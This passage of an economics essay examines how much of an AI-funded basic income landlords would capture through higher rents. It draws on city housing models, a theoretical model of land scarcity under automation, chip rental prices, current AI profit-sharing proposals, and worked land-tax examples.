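The New York model cannot show such a split because each zone has a single price per square foot. In the model, when a rich couple gives up a spare room, a poorer tenant can use the space. In a real city, an owner would first have to divide the flat, which takes time and often a permit.

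*Income Distribution and Housing Prices* (Määttänen and Terviö, 2013) instead assumes that nobody can build or divide homes. The model ranks homes by quality, and richer households live in better ones. The price of a home equals the price of the worst home plus what buyers will pay for each step up in quality from there. If poorer households can pay more, the lower steps cost more, which raises the price of every home above them.

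They applied the model to six American metropolitan areas, comparing house prices in 2007 with what prices would have been if all incomes had grown at the same rate since 1998. Rising inequality had lowered average prices by between 0 and 10% across the areas, and had raised prices only in the top tenth of the market. A basic income would reduce inequality, so the model implies that it could raise average house prices even if total income stayed the same, and that some net contributors would pay more for their homes. Widerquist's downward pressure might appear only near the top of the market, at least until builders respond.

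*Curbing Rising Housing Costs* (Abramson and Landvoigt, 2025) uses a similar model of San Francisco with 13 levels of housing quality. Giving each home buyer $100,000 raised rents and the price of every type of home for sale. But the model holds the supply of homes fixed and leaves out the cost of funding the grants, which go only to households that buy a home. Such a grant is closer to a farm payment per acre than to a tax-funded basic income.

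### How far to trust the falls in rent

Landlords' capture share looks negative under the general income tax, because a tenant outside Manhattan would pay about $700 less a year for the same flat and still receive her $5,000. But rents fall largely because the city becomes poorer, and most households lose from the policy. The 38% who gain are mostly poor, so their gains are large enough to raise average welfare.

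The model's residents also cut their work by more than the evidence suggests they would. The payment equals about 4% of average earnings, and even when it costs residents nothing, hours fall by 5%, or 2.8% after weighting by productivity. Evidence from lotteries and experiments, discussed earlier, suggests that a payment worth 10% of wages reduces work by only about 1%.

The labor supply elasticity behind this response is 1.1, while studies of individual workers put it between 0 and 0.5. When Esmkhani and colleagues raised it to 2.0, rents outside Manhattan fell by 3.4% instead of 2.6%. They did not try a lower value, which would probably have made the fall smaller.

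Savings may also respond too strongly, because the model holds the interest rate fixed. This is reasonable for one city, since New Yorkers' savings have little effect on world interest rates. If a whole country saved less, interest rates would rise and encourage people to save more. Wealth would then fall by less than 15%, and rents would probably fall less too.

The results describe a city that has fully adjusted to the policy. Poorer tenants would have more to spend from the first payment, but households would take years to run down their savings. Rents on cheap flats could therefore rise for some time before the city's lower wealth began to pull them down.

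Favilukis and colleagues used the 2018 model to simulate a large increase in housing vouchers, paid for by making local taxes more progressive. Rents fell by 0.4%, even though households had to spend the extra money on housing, because the taxes' effect on work outweighed the subsidy. Real vouchers use federal money, most of which comes from taxpayers outside the city, so the simulation is weak evidence of their effect on local rents.

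Finally, the population in the model is fixed. If New York alone paid a basic income, poorer people might move in and taxpayers might move out, until the city could no longer afford the payments. A basic income funded from outside the city would attract people without driving anyone away. With the New York values in the formula for a payment that people can move to the city to receive, landlords' share rises from 16% to 27% if the population grows by 1% for each 1% gain in residents' income.

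*Affordable Housing and City Welfare* (Favilukis, Mabille and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2023) later added migration between cities to the underlying model, but used it to study housing policy rather than a basic income. Van Nieuwerburgh and co-authors (2024) have since built a model of the San Francisco Bay Area that has many neighborhoods and costly moves, and can also follow a city while it adjusts. Simulating a basic income in such a model would be a much better test of what happens to rents in the first years.

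### National models and money from AI profits

Recent models of a national basic income focus on work, saving and inequality, and rents are not among their main results. They do show that a basic income need not make a country poorer. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2024) models replacing existing American income support with a basic income funded by a consumption tax. Output and employment rise if total spending stays the same, but fall if the payment is $1,000 a month. Higher output would remove one of the main reasons rents fall in the New York model.

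Larger payments bring larger tax effects. Awal and Hashmi (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy*, estimate that $10,000 a year would require a 43% increase in income taxes and lower average welfare by 6.2%. In the New York model, by contrast, doubling the payment to $10,000 per household more than doubles the welfare gain. The two models differ in many ways. For example, Awal and Hashmi's includes entrepreneurs, whose investment suffers. Weston (2026), in *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium*, finds that a larger basic income does not move the stock market steadily in one direction.

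Of the five ways of funding the basic income, the mix of wealth and corporate taxes most closely resembles paying for it from AI profits. If only New York received the payments and the AI companies' shareholders lived elsewhere, the case funded with money from outside the city would be a closer match, and landlords might capture about 15%.

A national scheme is different because many of the shareholders live in the country that makes the payments and would otherwise have spent or invested those profits themselves, partly on housing. Suppose they would have put 5 cents of each dollar toward housing, while recipients initially put 21 cents toward it, as in the first worked example. Each dollar transferred then adds 16 cents to housing demand instead of 21. If everyone competes for the same homes, with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.7, landlords gain about 13 cents per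 dollar instead of 17.5.

The 5 cents is only an illustration, but very rich shareholders probably spend a small part of each extra dollar on ordinary housing, so taxing them would offset less of the recipients' demand than a general income tax would. The offset would be smaller still in a country where foreigners own most of the companies that pay the tax, since much of the money would come from abroad.

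## An automated economy in which land stays scarce

The New York and national models describe economies much like today's. By the time automation could fund a large payment, machines might make most goods very cheaply, but the amount of land would be the same.

A common argument is that tenants would do badly in such an economy. Firms pay workers well today because they can't produce much without them. Once machines can do any job and firms can build more machines, production is limited not by labor but by things nobody can build, such as land and some minerals. Firms bid against one another for these things, real wages fall, and the owners collect the gains. Tenants could lose out even if factories needed hardly any land. A worker whose pay still bought the same amount of manufactured goods would be worse off if richer people outbid her for homes near the center and she had to travel farther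 each day.

A cash payment lets that worker bid more for housing. Whether it gets her a better home or only raises land prices depends partly on what everyone does with the money they save because goods are cheap.

### Three goods and one identity

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) presents a theoretical model with three goods. The first is an automated good, made by machines, which gets cheaper as the machines improve. The second is in fixed supply, and this section takes it to be land. The third is a basic resource, such as human time, that people can use directly, for example by giving piano lessons, or turn into automated goods by running machines. Song measures all prices in units of this resource.

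Write M for the total amount of the resource and qX for the part that people spend on automated goods, where q is the price and X the quantity. What remains for direct use is M − qX. In Song's model people always split the rest of their spending between land and the resource in the same proportion, β to γ. If p is the price of using a unit of land and S is the amount of land (not the supply elasticity, as in earlier formulas), then

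pS = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

The left side is the total scarcity rent on land. Since M, β and γ are fixed, this rent can rise only if spending on automated goods falls.

Suppose M is 100, β is 3 and γ is 7, and people spend 60 on automated goods. They use the other 40 directly, and land earns 3/7 of 40, or about 17. If automated goods become so cheap that people get all they want for 10, land earns 3/7 of 90, or about 39. But if lower prices lead people to buy so much more that they spend 70, land earns about 13.

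Rent also could not exceed 43 (3/7 of 100), or 30% of all spending, even if automated goods cost nothing. This limit follows from assuming a fixed split between land and the resource. In practice, housing demand responds less to price than the model assumes, which would push rents higher, and less to income, which would hold them down.

### When cheaper goods make land dearer

Whether people spend more or less on a good that gets cheaper depends on how quickly they tire of it. Song measures this by how much the value of one more unit falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. If it falls by more than 1%, people spend less on the good and bid more for land. If it falls by less than 1%, they buy so much more of the good that their spending on it rises, and land gets cheaper. If it falls by exactly 1%, neither their spending on the good nor the price of land changes.

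Song simulated all three cases using invented numbers, with machines becoming 100,000 times more productive. The table gives the starting and final values that Song's equations imply.

| Fall in the value of an extra unit when consumption rises by 1% | Share of the resource spent on automated goods | Price of land |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 62% → 99.5% | 3.8 → 0.05 |
| 1% | 67% → 67% | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| 1.8% | 72% → 0.9% | 2.8 → 9.9 |

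The same technology can therefore make land almost worthless or more than triple its price. Food is the clearest real example of a good that people tire of quickly. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because people could only eat so much more as food got cheaper. Computing may have followed the same pattern. In a 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing had been falling, even though the number of transistors had grown at least a trillionfold.

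Song's identity applies when nobody can add land or build more on it. If higher rents lead to construction, the price of land also depends on how much gets built.

### Moving cash from one person to another

A tax-funded transfer does not change the total amount of money. In Song's model, moving a dollar from one person to another changes the price of land only if the two people would spend different amounts of that dollar on land.

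Suppose a rich person spends 10 cents of an extra dollar on automated goods and 30% of the remaining 90 cents on land, which is 27 cents. A poor person spends 60 cents on automated goods and 30% of the remaining 40 cents on land, which is 12 cents. Moving a dollar from the rich person to the poor one reduces spending on land by 15 cents. Landowners then earn less, so they also spend less on land. If they spend 27 cents of each dollar on it, like the rich person, total rents fall by about 21 cents.

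Rents fall here because the rich person already has nearly all the automated goods she wants. People like her also cause automation to raise land prices in the last row of the table, so a payment to the poor would partly undo the increase in that case.

Housing data are less encouraging, because poor households spend a larger share of their budgets on housing. In the last section's example, recipients spend 21 cents of each dollar on housing and shareholders spend 5 cents. If landowners also spend 5 cents, each dollar transferred raises total rents by about 17 cents in Song's model, compared with 13 cents in the earlier calculation, which allowed for new construction.

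### Equal cash without land

Song also works out how much land each person ends up using once everyone has as many automated goods as they want. Let δ be the share of remaining spending that goes to land, or β / (β + γ). Then

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of cash + δ × share of land owned

Cash here means a person's income apart from land rents, after paying for automated goods. Suppose 100 people have equal amounts of cash, but ten of them own all the land equally. With δ at 0.3, each of the 90 people without land gets 0.7 of an equal share, while each landowner gets 3.7 times an equal share because she also has rent to spend.

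A larger payment to everyone would not change these shares. If everyone's cash doubled, the price of land would double too, and a person without land would still get 0.7 of an equal share. She would spend 30 cents of each extra dollar on the same land as before and keep the other 70 cents. The capture share is therefore 30%, as in the fixed-supply row of the first worked example.

In this example, giving everyone an equal share of land ownership would give all 100 people equal access to land. But in other cases it can make access less equal. Suppose a retired homeowner has 30% of the cash and owns 70% of the land, while a young professional has the reverse. If δ is 0.5, each gets access to half the land. If a reform then splits ownership equally, the professional gets 60% and the retiree 40%, because the retiree has lost some of the land that made up for her low income.

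Song simulated this with 200 people and measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. Equalizing land raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.12 when the people with the most cash owned the least land, and lowered it from 0.23 to 0.12 when they owned the most. Real economies are closer to the second case because people with high incomes usually own more property, though retired homeowners are a large exception.

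### Computing capacity and electricity

Owners of computer chips can also earn scarcity rents, but these may not last. Song compares two cases. In the first, demand for AI services and the stock of chips are both fixed, but better software lets each chip do more. Capacity soon exceeds demand, and the rent falls from 64 to nearly zero in Song's simulation. In the second, chips put a hard limit on AI use that stays below what people want, so owners can charge whatever the last customer is willing to pay, however little the service costs to run. The rent rises from 446 to 607, out of total resources of 1,000.

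Chip prices in 2026 look more like the case of a hard limit. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that renting an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, cost $3.28 an hour on September 7, up 22% in a month. Old chips normally get cheaper when better ones arrive, but companies that could not get enough of the newer chips were apparently renting H100s instead.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, the trading platform that supplied those prices, gives another reason why old chips keep earning. Developers publish open-weight models, so anyone can run them on rented hardware. The cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Demand for these models can keep older chips in use.

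Chip rental prices are volatile, and different measures disagree. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), H100 deals in mid-October averaged $2.74 an hour, well below the median advertised price of $3.53. For the newer B200, the September price was $6.75 an hour, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 in late November. The two B200 figures come from different sources, so the gap may not be a real increase. Part of any rental price pays for electricity and the chip itself.

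A chip shortage should end sooner than a shortage of city land because factories can make more chips, though they take years to expand. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* nonetheless treats computers and robots as the lasting bottleneck. In its framework, software improves faster than people can build the machines to run it, and the owners of those machines eventually receive almost all income. The framework doesn't treat land separately, so it can't show whether land or machines would be scarcer.

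Even if chip owners became extremely rich, they might not capture much of a basic income. Most of their revenue comes from companies, and a household that receives $1,000 a month would probably spend little of it on AI services. Chip owners' profits matter more as a way to fund the basic income.

Song also lists energy connections among the things that stay scarce while software gets cheap. A data center can't use more electricity than its grid connection allows. Whoever controls the connection can keep charging for it if customers always want more computing, but it stops being valuable if better chips let the data center meet all their demand within that limit. If data centers bid up the price of electricity, households would pay more with or without a basic income. The payments themselves add little to demand for electricity, because few people use much more of it when their income rises.

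### What people will buy next

In Song's identity, the price of land depends on whether people keep spending on machine-made goods as these goods get cheaper. The economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch disagree about whether people will.

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to shift toward what he calls the relational sector, where buyers value a person's involvement, as with teachers, nurses, therapists and performers. He bases this partly on how rich households already spend. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He also cites research finding that rising incomes explain over 75% of the past shift from farming to factories and then services, and that changes in relative prices explain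 the rest.

The other reason is rank, since people want some things more when others can't have them. This desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay about twice as much for a product once they learned that some randomly chosen participants couldn't get it. In another, people valued a human-made art print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. These results show that people value exclusivity, but not how much of their income they would spend on it.

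Trammell set out the opposing case in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend nearly everything on singers. Singers still receive almost none of our spending today, because people invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Trammell expects advanced AI to keep inventing goods that people prefer to more concerts.

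In another of Trammell's examples, the original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as competitors created many new drinks. If the only other soda had been 7Up, drinkers would have tired of it and valued Coke more. Human services also take up the buyer's time, so people might skip even a free concert if machines offered much better ways to spend an evening.

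Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. A machine might do nearly all of a doctor's work, yet patients might still pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis. The sectors Imas has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell objects that the spending of today's rich shows only what people buy from today's range of goods, and that range will change. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) supports Imas by citing the record 159 million people who attended shows put on by the concert company Live Nation in 2025. But that figure does little to settle the dispute, because spending on concerts can grow while remaining a tiny share of total spending.

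Imas and Trammell are also partly answering different questions. Imas asks where spending and jobs go as today's goods get cheap, while Trammell asks whether workers keep a large share of income in the very long run. Imas could be right about the first decades and Trammell about what follows. Imas says nobody has the data on consumer demand needed to settle the matter.

If Imas is right that spending on machine-made goods will fall, Song's model predicts higher land prices. Land prices would rise less, or even fall, if Trammell is right that new products will keep absorbing people's money. In this model, the conditions that favor jobs in human services therefore also raise rents.

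A universal payment would also affect human services and exclusive goods differently from land. More demand for tutors and carers would raise their pay, and with it the price of their services to recipients. But many of these workers would be recipients themselves, and people who lost other jobs to automation would move into this work, which would limit the price increase. The supply of the best seats at a concert is fixed, so any extra money people spend on them only raises the price. Most households spend too little on exclusive goods for this to absorb much of a basic income.

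Some spending on rank is wasted even though no seller captures it by charging more for the same service. If both sides in a lawsuit use their payments to hire twice as many lawyers at the same rates, neither has a better chance of winning.

### Land's share so far

History gives some support to the view that people find ways around scarce land. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, puts natural resource owners' share of the world's income at about 5%. That share was much higher in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering. The main example is farming, where people have learned to grow far more food on each acre. The more landowners earn, the more an inventor can gain by finding a way to use less land.

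Trammell expects the share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the planet. People would then compete with machines for ordinary land, not only for good locations.

The 5% understates how much tenants pay because of scarcity, since Trammell separates the value of land itself from the value of being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's value lies in the building and, in a city, in its location. But nobody can reproduce that location, so what a landlord charges for the location is still a scarcity rent.

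Song cites Matthew Rognlie's work on capital income, and a history of house prices from 1870 to 2012 by Knoll, Schularick and Steger, as evidence that productivity growth can shift spending toward things whose supply is hard to expand. Rognlie's work suggests that housing behaves differently from machines. According to Trammell, when Rognlie excluded housing and adjusted for depreciation and price changes, the amount of capital in twentieth-century Britain and France and its share of income moved in opposite directions. Economists expect this of machines that need workers, because the return on each machine falls as their number grows.

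### Could city rents fall?

Trammell expects ordinary houses to lose value relative to other assets. The very rich might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but they will not want a million family homes around Kansas City. Being close to other people will also matter less once machines do most of the work. Automation could lower rents by making building cheaper, reducing the need to live near a job, and making travel faster or easier.

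Suppose $800 of a $1,200 rent pays for the building and $400 for the land, and robots halve the cost of building. If builders can easily get sites and permits, they compete until the rent has fallen by about $400. But when local rules fix the number of homes, tenants bid as much as before and the landowner collects the $400 saving. Cheaper construction therefore helps tenants only if it leads to more housing. Supply also mattered in the first worked example, where raising its elasticity from 0.5 to 2 more than halved landlords' share of a cash payment.

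A national basic income would make it easier to leave an expensive city, as some households left Manhattan in the New York model. The fall in San Francisco's rents during the pandemic shows how much a city's rents can depend on people needing to live near their offices. Rents there have since risen quickly as the AI industry has grown, so location still matters to the people who build AI.

People also live in cities to be near friends, partners, schools and entertainment. If Imas is right that more spending will go to in-person services, people will have a strong reason to stay near them. Rents might then fall in office districts and rise in lively neighborhoods or beside the sea, while average rents change less.

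Better transport increases the amount of land from which people can reach a city. If that area is roughly a circle, travelling 20% faster makes the area within a given travel time 44% larger. Driverless cars could have a similar effect without going any faster, if passengers were willing to travel longer because they could sleep or work on the way. Land near the edge would gain value, and central land would lose some. But more cars also mean more traffic, and Trammell includes restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths among the goods that could stay scarce.

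A government could start a payment within months, but building homes takes longer because it requires permits and sites, and people need time to move. Rents could therefore rise in the first years even if automation eventually made housing cheaper.

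## Current plans to share AI profits, and who would gain from each

As of December 2026, none of the best-known plans for paying Americans a share of AI profits was law. They range from a tax-funded basic income to a gift of one SpaceX share per child. For tenants, the important differences are how much spendable money each plan would provide, how soon, and whether the government would take back any of landlords' gains.

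### Six plans

Sam Altman proposed the oldest of these plans in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year the government would take 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately held land, in cash. A national fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult. Altman expected each adult to get about $13,500 a year within a decade.

Altman has since put more weight on ownership. At a 2022 seminar, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he summed up his policy as "Make everybody an owner", because roughly half of Americans own no shares or land. He also warned that his economic ideas were probably bad and meant only as a starting point. In April 2026 his company, OpenAI, proposed a public wealth fund. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the starting money,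 and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund would give the government a stake in AI companies and pay people $1,000 a year from the fund, Fortune reported in June. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in 2026 a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains.

The other two plans are private promises. Anthropic announced on October 18 that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". Including earlier pledges by founders and employees, about 20% of the company's shares would go to the public good. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic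 Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that stockholders still had to approve the plan and that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The board could give the fund another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value grew by half from a set starting level. Anthropic has since gone public, so the pledged stake now has a market price. Its shares sold at $83 and closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

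Elon Musk has promised one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

| Plan | Who pays | What people receive | Status | Who else could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Owners of large companies and land | Cash and shares for every adult | Proposal | Landlords, minus the land tax |
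| Amodei | AI companies, or people selling assets at a profit | Regular cash | Proposal | Landlords |
| OpenAI's fund | Partly AI companies | Investment returns in cash | Proposal | Landlords; owners who sell shares to the fund |
| Sanders | Shareholders of AI companies | $1,000 a year | Bill, not passed | Landlords |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Possibly payments to chosen groups | Company pledge | Landlords, if recipients live close together |
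| Musk | Musk, or all shareholders if SpaceX issues new shares | One share per child | Promise | Almost nobody at first |

The plans would pay very different amounts. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $50 billion for each $1 trillion of the company's value, enough for a one-time payment of about $150 per American. Sanders's $1,000 would cost about $340 billion a year if everyone received it. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need $6.8 trillion to cover that. Altman's $13,500 per adult would cost ten times as much as Sanders's payment.

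If landlords took 17.5% of the cash, as in the first worked example, a tenant would lose about $15 of the $83 a month from Sanders's plan, and about $197 of the $1,125 a month from Altman's if she received all of it in cash. Payments from Anthropic's fund to laid-off workers across the country would hardly affect rents, because few recipients would live in any one city.

A public wealth fund could also enrich people who already own AI shares. If the government buys shares with tax money, it competes with other investors, and existing owners may be able to sell at a higher price before citizens receive anything. This doesn't happen if companies give shares to the fund.

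### How a land tax recovers part of a rent increase

Altman's plan is unusual in taxing one of the assets whose owners would gain from the payments. Suppose a site earns its owner R a year, and the interest rate is r. Without a tax, buyers would pay R / r for it, as in the earlier calculation for a flat. Now let the government charge a fraction t of the site's price, P, every year. Buyers will pay a price at which the income left after tax equals the interest they could earn on the same money:

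R − t × P = r × P

This gives

P = R / (r + t)

and the government collects t × P, so its share of the land's income is

t / (r + t)

At an interest rate of 5% and a tax of 2.5%, that share is a third. In the last section's example, $400 of the $1,200 monthly rent was for the land, or $4,800 a year. The site would sell for $96,000 without the tax and $64,000 with it. The owner would pay $1,600 a year in tax and keep $3,200, which is 5% of $64,000.

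Landlords can't pass this tax on to tenants. A landlord owes the same amount even if the flat is empty, and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, so tenants have no reason to pay more than before.

If a $1,000 monthly payment then raises the rent by $175, and the whole increase goes to the land, the site earns another $2,100 a year. Its price rises by $28,000 instead of the $42,000 calculated earlier, and the government collects an extra $700 a year. The tenant still loses 17.5 cents of each dollar she receives to higher rent, but the landlord keeps less than 12 cents of that, and the government can return almost 6 cents to the public.

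At the same interest rate, a 5% tax would collect half of the land's income and a 10% tax would collect two thirds. AI could change the interest rate, and a higher rate would reduce the share collected. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth. If that took the rate from 5% to 6%, a 2.5% tax would collect 29% of the land's income. If buyers expected land income to grow by 2% a year, they would pay more for the site, and at 5% interest the 2.5% tax would collect 45% of its current income.

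### Objections to taxing land

Land and buildings usually sell together, so assessors have to estimate how much of a price is for the land. They can base their estimates on sales of empty lots and of buildings that the buyer then demolishes. But if they mistakenly attributed the value of a new kitchen to the land, the owner would pay tax for improving the flat.

Bill Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a broader objection at the GovAI seminar. If a government taxes some kinds of wealth, people move their money into others, such as gold, art or bank accounts. This objection is weak for land, because owners can sell a site but nobody can take it abroad or make it disappear. Gale himself called land and the market value of companies good targets for a tax.

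Some owners have valuable land but little cash. A widow whose house stands on land worth $400,000 with the tax in place would owe $10,000 a year. Altman's payment would cover this if she could sell the shares included in it, but Sanders's $1,000 would not. The government could let her postpone the tax, with interest, until someone sells the house, but it would then have less money for payments in the early years.

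Recent buyers have a stronger complaint, because the price they paid didn't reflect the tax. Suppose a couple bought a $400,000 home, half of it land value, with a $360,000 mortgage. The tax would cut the land's value by a third, leaving them with a home worth about $333,000, less than they owe.

The payments would offset some of this loss by raising income from land. In the worked example, the $1,000 payment raises the site's income from $4,800 to $6,900 a year, so its price after tax is $92,000, only $4,000 less than before either policy. A smaller payment would offset much less. Announcing the tax ten years in advance would reduce the immediate fall in land prices from a third to about a fifth. Prices would still fall immediately because buyers would expect the tax.

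A government could avoid the loss altogether by taxing only the increase in each site's value since the payments began. It would still collect a third of any rise the payments caused. But it would collect nothing from the income that land already earns, so this version could limit landowners' gains but not fund a large basic income.

The largest obstacle is probably political. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments tax the income from fixed resources much less than economic theory recommends. Such a tax would immediately lower the wealth of homeowners, who are numerous, while the payments would depend on future governments keeping their promises.

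Equal payments would make many homeowners better off overall. Altman's essay valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. If both grew at the same rate, land would fund about $5,000 of each adult's $13,500 annual payment. A couple would then receive $10,000 a year from the land tax, as much as they would pay on land worth $400,000.

### What else could a government tax in this way?

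The case for taxing land is that a tax can't reduce its supply. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to an economy in which labor no longer matters and production needs only machines and a fixed resource. In that economy, if the government can't raise taxes on consumption any further, it should raise the tax on the fixed resource until people who own more of it no longer tend to be better off than others. The rate this requires depends on how unequally people own the resource.

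Korinek and Lockwood also consider a government that can't tell whether income comes from land or machines and has to tax both at one rate. Taxing machines discourages people from building them. Korinek and Lockwood show that the best single rate is still higher than it would be without land, because part of the tax falls on land, whose supply the tax can't reduce.

Their other possible targets include radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earth metals, and datasets that nobody can recreate. The supply of some of these looks fixed but can grow. High rare earth prices lead companies to search for more deposits, and a heavy tax would discourage that search. Similarly, owners of computer chips earned large scarcity rents in 2026, but those profits also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

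A consumption tax also recovers some scarcity rent. If it adds 25% to prices, it takes a fifth of whatever landlords spend, including what they gained from other people's basic incomes. But it takes the same fraction of what tenants spend, so it does not single out landlords. Korinek and Lockwood's results are theoretical and do not measure who would bear any of these taxes in practice.

### Cash, shares or free services

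Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control people would have over the machines and companies that produce most income once AI can do every job. A basic income gives people very little control, because they depend on the state to keep taxing companies and paying out the money. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state own shares and vote as a shareholder, while under universal basic capital each person owns shares directly. Either form of ownership would still bring in dividends if a company moved abroad, where the government might no longer be able to tax it.

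Rents respond to how much people can spend now, so a sovereign wealth fund that pays out its returns, as OpenAI and Sanders propose, has the same effect on rents as a basic income. Someone who gets $1,000 from a fund will bid as much for a flat as someone who gets $1,000 funded by a tax. Alaska already pays residents a dividend from its own sovereign wealth fund.

Giving people shares that they can't sell or borrow against delays much of the pressure on rents. Suppose each adult receives $60,000 of shares that pay dividends of 2% a year. The dividends give each person only $100 a month to spend, whereas someone who could sell the shares could use the whole $60,000 as a deposit on a home. In his essay, Altman proposed making contracts to sell or borrow against future payments unenforceable, though mainly to stop people from giving up their later income.

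Some of the increase in rents would come before the larger dividends do. A worker saving for retirement could save less of her wages and rent a larger flat straight away. A poor tenant with no savings could not do this, and her rent might rise before she had any more money to pay it. Sale prices could rise even before rents, because buyers would expect tenants to have larger dividends later.

If companies reinvest their profits well, later dividends will be larger and will eventually affect rents more. Delaying payments helps tenants only if builders add housing in the meantime. In the first worked example, new construction cut landlords' share of the cash from 30% to 17.5%. That benefit has to be weighed against the years poor families would spend without money they could have used.

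Broad ownership matters for more than rents. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which people receive automation profits in proportion to their existing wealth. Automation lowers household consumption in a scenario with concentrated ownership and raises it in one with broader ownership. But the second scenario also has faster productivity growth and less disruption for workers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership.

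Free services affect rents through the money they save people. If a government spends $1,000 a month per household on free childcare, transport and health care, a family that had been spending $300 a month on these has $300 more for everything else. Its demand for housing rises about 30% as much as it would with $1,000 in cash. The disadvantage is that free services can be worth less to families than they cost to provide, as food boxes in Mexico were. Making services free also produces queues if there are too few doctors or childcare places.

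### Free housing and more building

The universal basic services that Trammell and Ho describe would include housing, which even Norway and Sweden do not provide free to everyone. The effect on landlords' incomes would depend on where the homes come from.

If the government rented existing flats from private landlords and let people live in them free, it would be running a housing voucher program with no tenant payments and no waiting list. Tenants would have no financial reason to accept a smaller flat, so the government would have to limit each household's space. It would also have to bargain with landlords who knew it needed their flats. Landlords could easily gain more from this than from a basic income that cost the same.

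Building new homes has the opposite effect. Let the government add b percent to the amount of housing when it starts paying people cash. The market balance from the first section becomes

S × p + b = Y × m − D × p

where p is the percentage rise in rents, m is the payment as a percentage of income, and S, D and Y are the elasticities of supply, demand and income. The rent increase is therefore

p = (Y × m − b) / (S + D)

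In the first worked example, adding 5% to the housing stock would reduce the tenant's rent increase from $175 to $125, and landlords' share of the payment from 17.5% to 12.5%. The government would have to add 17.5% to the stock to prevent any rent increase.

Even 5% would take about five years to build at San Francisco's recent pace. Robots could speed up the work, but the government would still need sites and permits. If it bought the sites at market prices, landowners would receive part of the building budget. It would pay them less if it used land it already owns, or allowed taller buildings on private land so that each site held more homes. The extra homes would also lower rents for people who receive no payment, which neither cash nor shares can do.

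### Who bears a tax on AI companies

AI companies might pass a tax on to their customers or workers, which would change how much people gain from the payments it funds. How much they pass on depends mainly on whether the tax falls on excess profits or on the ordinary return that investors need.

Korinek and Lockwood argue for heavy taxes on monopoly profits because shareholders would bear them rather than customers. Suppose a company earns far more than its investors required because it has few competitors. It already charges the price that earns it the most, and that price still earns it the most if the government takes 30% of the profit, so the company has no reason to charge customers more.

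By contrast, customers bear much of a tax on ordinary returns. Suppose a data center would earn investors 5% a year, the same as they could get elsewhere. If the tax cuts this to 4%, they invest elsewhere. With fewer data centers, AI services become scarcer and more expensive until new data centers earn 5% after tax.

A cash-flow tax is meant to fall only on excess profit, by letting companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once. Say a company spends $100 on equipment that brings in $110 a year later. At a tax rate of 30%, the deduction saves it $30, so the equipment costs it $70. It then pays $33 in tax on the income and keeps $77, which is a 10% return on its $70, the same rate as without the tax. This works only if the government refunds part of the losses on failed projects. Korinek and Lockwood add that a high profit may be a reward for taking a large risk rather than excess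 profit.

Altman's yearly tax in shares makes no such distinction. If a company handed over 2.5% of its shares each year, its original owners would have about 78% of it left after ten years. Investors who wanted a 5% return would need projects that earn about 7.5%, so some projects would never happen. Taxing land doesn't cause this problem, because land exists without investment. But companies have a share price, which makes their value easy to measure, as Altman pointed out at the GovAI seminar.

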